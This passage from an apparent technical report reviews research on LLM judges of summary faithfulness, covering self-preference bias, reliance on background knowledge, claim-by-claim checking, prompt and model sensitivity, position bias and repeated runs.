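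The ACUEval paper repeated G-Eval's comparison of human summaries with GPT-3.5's to test for bias. When StableBeluga graded whole summaries, it scored GPT-3.5's higher on average, even where people had preferred the human ones. With ACUEval, the human summaries scored higher in those cases, but GPT-3.5's still scored slightly higher where people had rated the two equally good.

This is only indirect evidence about self-preference, because StableBeluga wrote none of the summaries. The comparison also uses people's preferences as a guide to faithfulness, but people may prefer a well-written summary that contains an error.

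In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave StableBeluga the list of claims in place of the summary and asked for a single grade. The bias fell by a similar amount, which suggests that checking the claims separately didn't cause the reduction. Rewriting the text as plain claims may remove much of the style that a judge responds to.

Neither change removes errors that the writer and the judge share. If both models have learned that a famous bridge won an award, the writer may add the award to a summary and the judge may accept it. The claim looks the same to the judge with or without the surrounding sentences. Extraction can also introduce bias if a model splits its own sentences in a way that raises its score.

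### Background knowledge

A judge that relies on what it learned in training can pass a true claim that the source doesn't contain, or reject a faithful claim that conflicts with that training. Suppose the Marlow bridge were real and had won its award, and the judge had learned that the bridge cost £45 million. The judge might pass the claim about the award and reject the claim that the bridge cost £42 million. Under the support rule, these two errors would cancel out, and the summary would still score 4/6. Under the contradiction rule, the award claim passes anyway, so only the rejected cost would change the score, from 5/6 to 4/6.

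Researchers can test whether a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the source by changing the source to contradict what the judge has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) did this for question answering, where a judge grades answers against a reference answer. Judges became less accurate when the reference was replaced with one that contradicted what they had learned, but lost almost no accuracy when the replacement agreed with it. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions, but they tended to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

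*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found a much smaller effect in text that models had written from given data. It compared 912 factual inputs with fictional and counterfactual versions of each. With Kimi as the judge, faithfulness scores on a scale of 1 to 5 were 0.030 lower for the fictional versions and 0.049 lower for the counterfactual ones. With DeepSeek as the judge, scores for the counterfactual versions were 0.177 lower. Both judges scored the same texts, so the difference between their results must come from the judges. Even so, the judges didn't penalize sentences they believed to be counterfactual more than human annotators did.

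The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A judge is more likely to rely on recall when answering a question about the world than when comparing a sentence with a set of data. For checking a summary of a news article about well-known people, the likelihood is probably somewhere in between.

Telling the judge to use only the source may not be enough. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models in general often fell back on stored knowledge when a prompt contradicted it, and that simple fine-tuning helped little. Some prompts even allow outside knowledge. The faithfulness prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets an answer include unverifiable knowledge unless the task, such as summarizing, requires it to stay with the context. Requiring a quotation should help with the award, because the source has no sentence about it to quote.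 But Tapwal and colleagues measured the effect of quotations on label bias, not on the use of background knowledge.

### Many claims in one call

Checking each claim separately takes more computation, so Wan and colleagues tried combining the steps. The table gives balanced accuracy on one set of summaries by older systems and two sets by language models.

| Method | Older systems | Language models, CNN and Daily Mail | Language models, BBC |
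|---|---|---|---|
| One grade for the summary | 81.1% | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| List and check claims in one call | 69.4% | 61.4% | 53.6% |
| Check all claims in one call | 86.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Check each claim in its own call | 86.2% | 89.5% | 78.4% |

On the language models' summaries, checking each claim in a separate call was 10 to 16 points more accurate than checking all the claims together, even though these summaries averaged only about three to six claims. Listing and checking the claims in the same call was worse than not splitting the summary.

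These gains may be smaller with current judges, since splitting barely helped GPT-4 in the MiniCheck tests. Separate calls may also increase self-preference, which Pombal and colleagues found to be slightly higher when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them together.

### Prompts, models and languages

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the number of calls. In a related test, Wan and colleagues asked StableBeluga whether summaries contained claims that experts had written. The model was right 59% of the time with a FActScore-style prompt and 77% with a plain instruction. Accuracy was also 77% when the prompt included some examples, but it fell to 37% when they added the source document, which the task didn't require.

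Changing the model while keeping the method can have an even larger effect. The smaller, 13-billion-parameter StableBeluga reached 80% balanced accuracy on the older systems' summaries. On the language models' summaries it scored 49% and 51%, no better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 90% and 78%. A developer who tested the smaller judge only on the older systems' summaries would have missed this failure.

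Changing a judge's reasoning setting can change its results. In Pombal and colleagues' test on instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 84% of criteria at its default reasoning setting and 92% at the low, medium and high settings. But its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63, so it may also have become less fair to other models.

There is less evidence on languages other than English. Sheth and colleagues tested judges in several languages, but on different texts in each, so their results can't show how much accuracy a judge loses outside English. A better-controlled test would use translations of the same sources and claims and count how many verdicts change.

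### Repeated runs

Judges that compare two texts can change their verdict when the order of the texts is reversed. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, this happened in 25% of comparisons for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant preference for one position. This bias doesn't apply to a judge that checks one claim at a time, but its verdicts can still vary from run to run.

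Many of these experiments can't show how much their results would vary if repeated. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* ran each judging condition once. Wan et al. and Tapwal et al. set their judges to always choose the most likely next word, which makes a result easier to reproduce but hides how close the judge was to a different verdict.

Repeating a check and taking the majority verdict can reduce random errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects each supported claim 10% of the time, at random. A faithful six-claim summary would pass the strict rule 53% of the time with one run per claim and 84% of the time with the majority of three runs. If the judge instead rejects the same claims every time, because they conflict with what it has learned, three runs would take three times as much compute and give the same verdicts.
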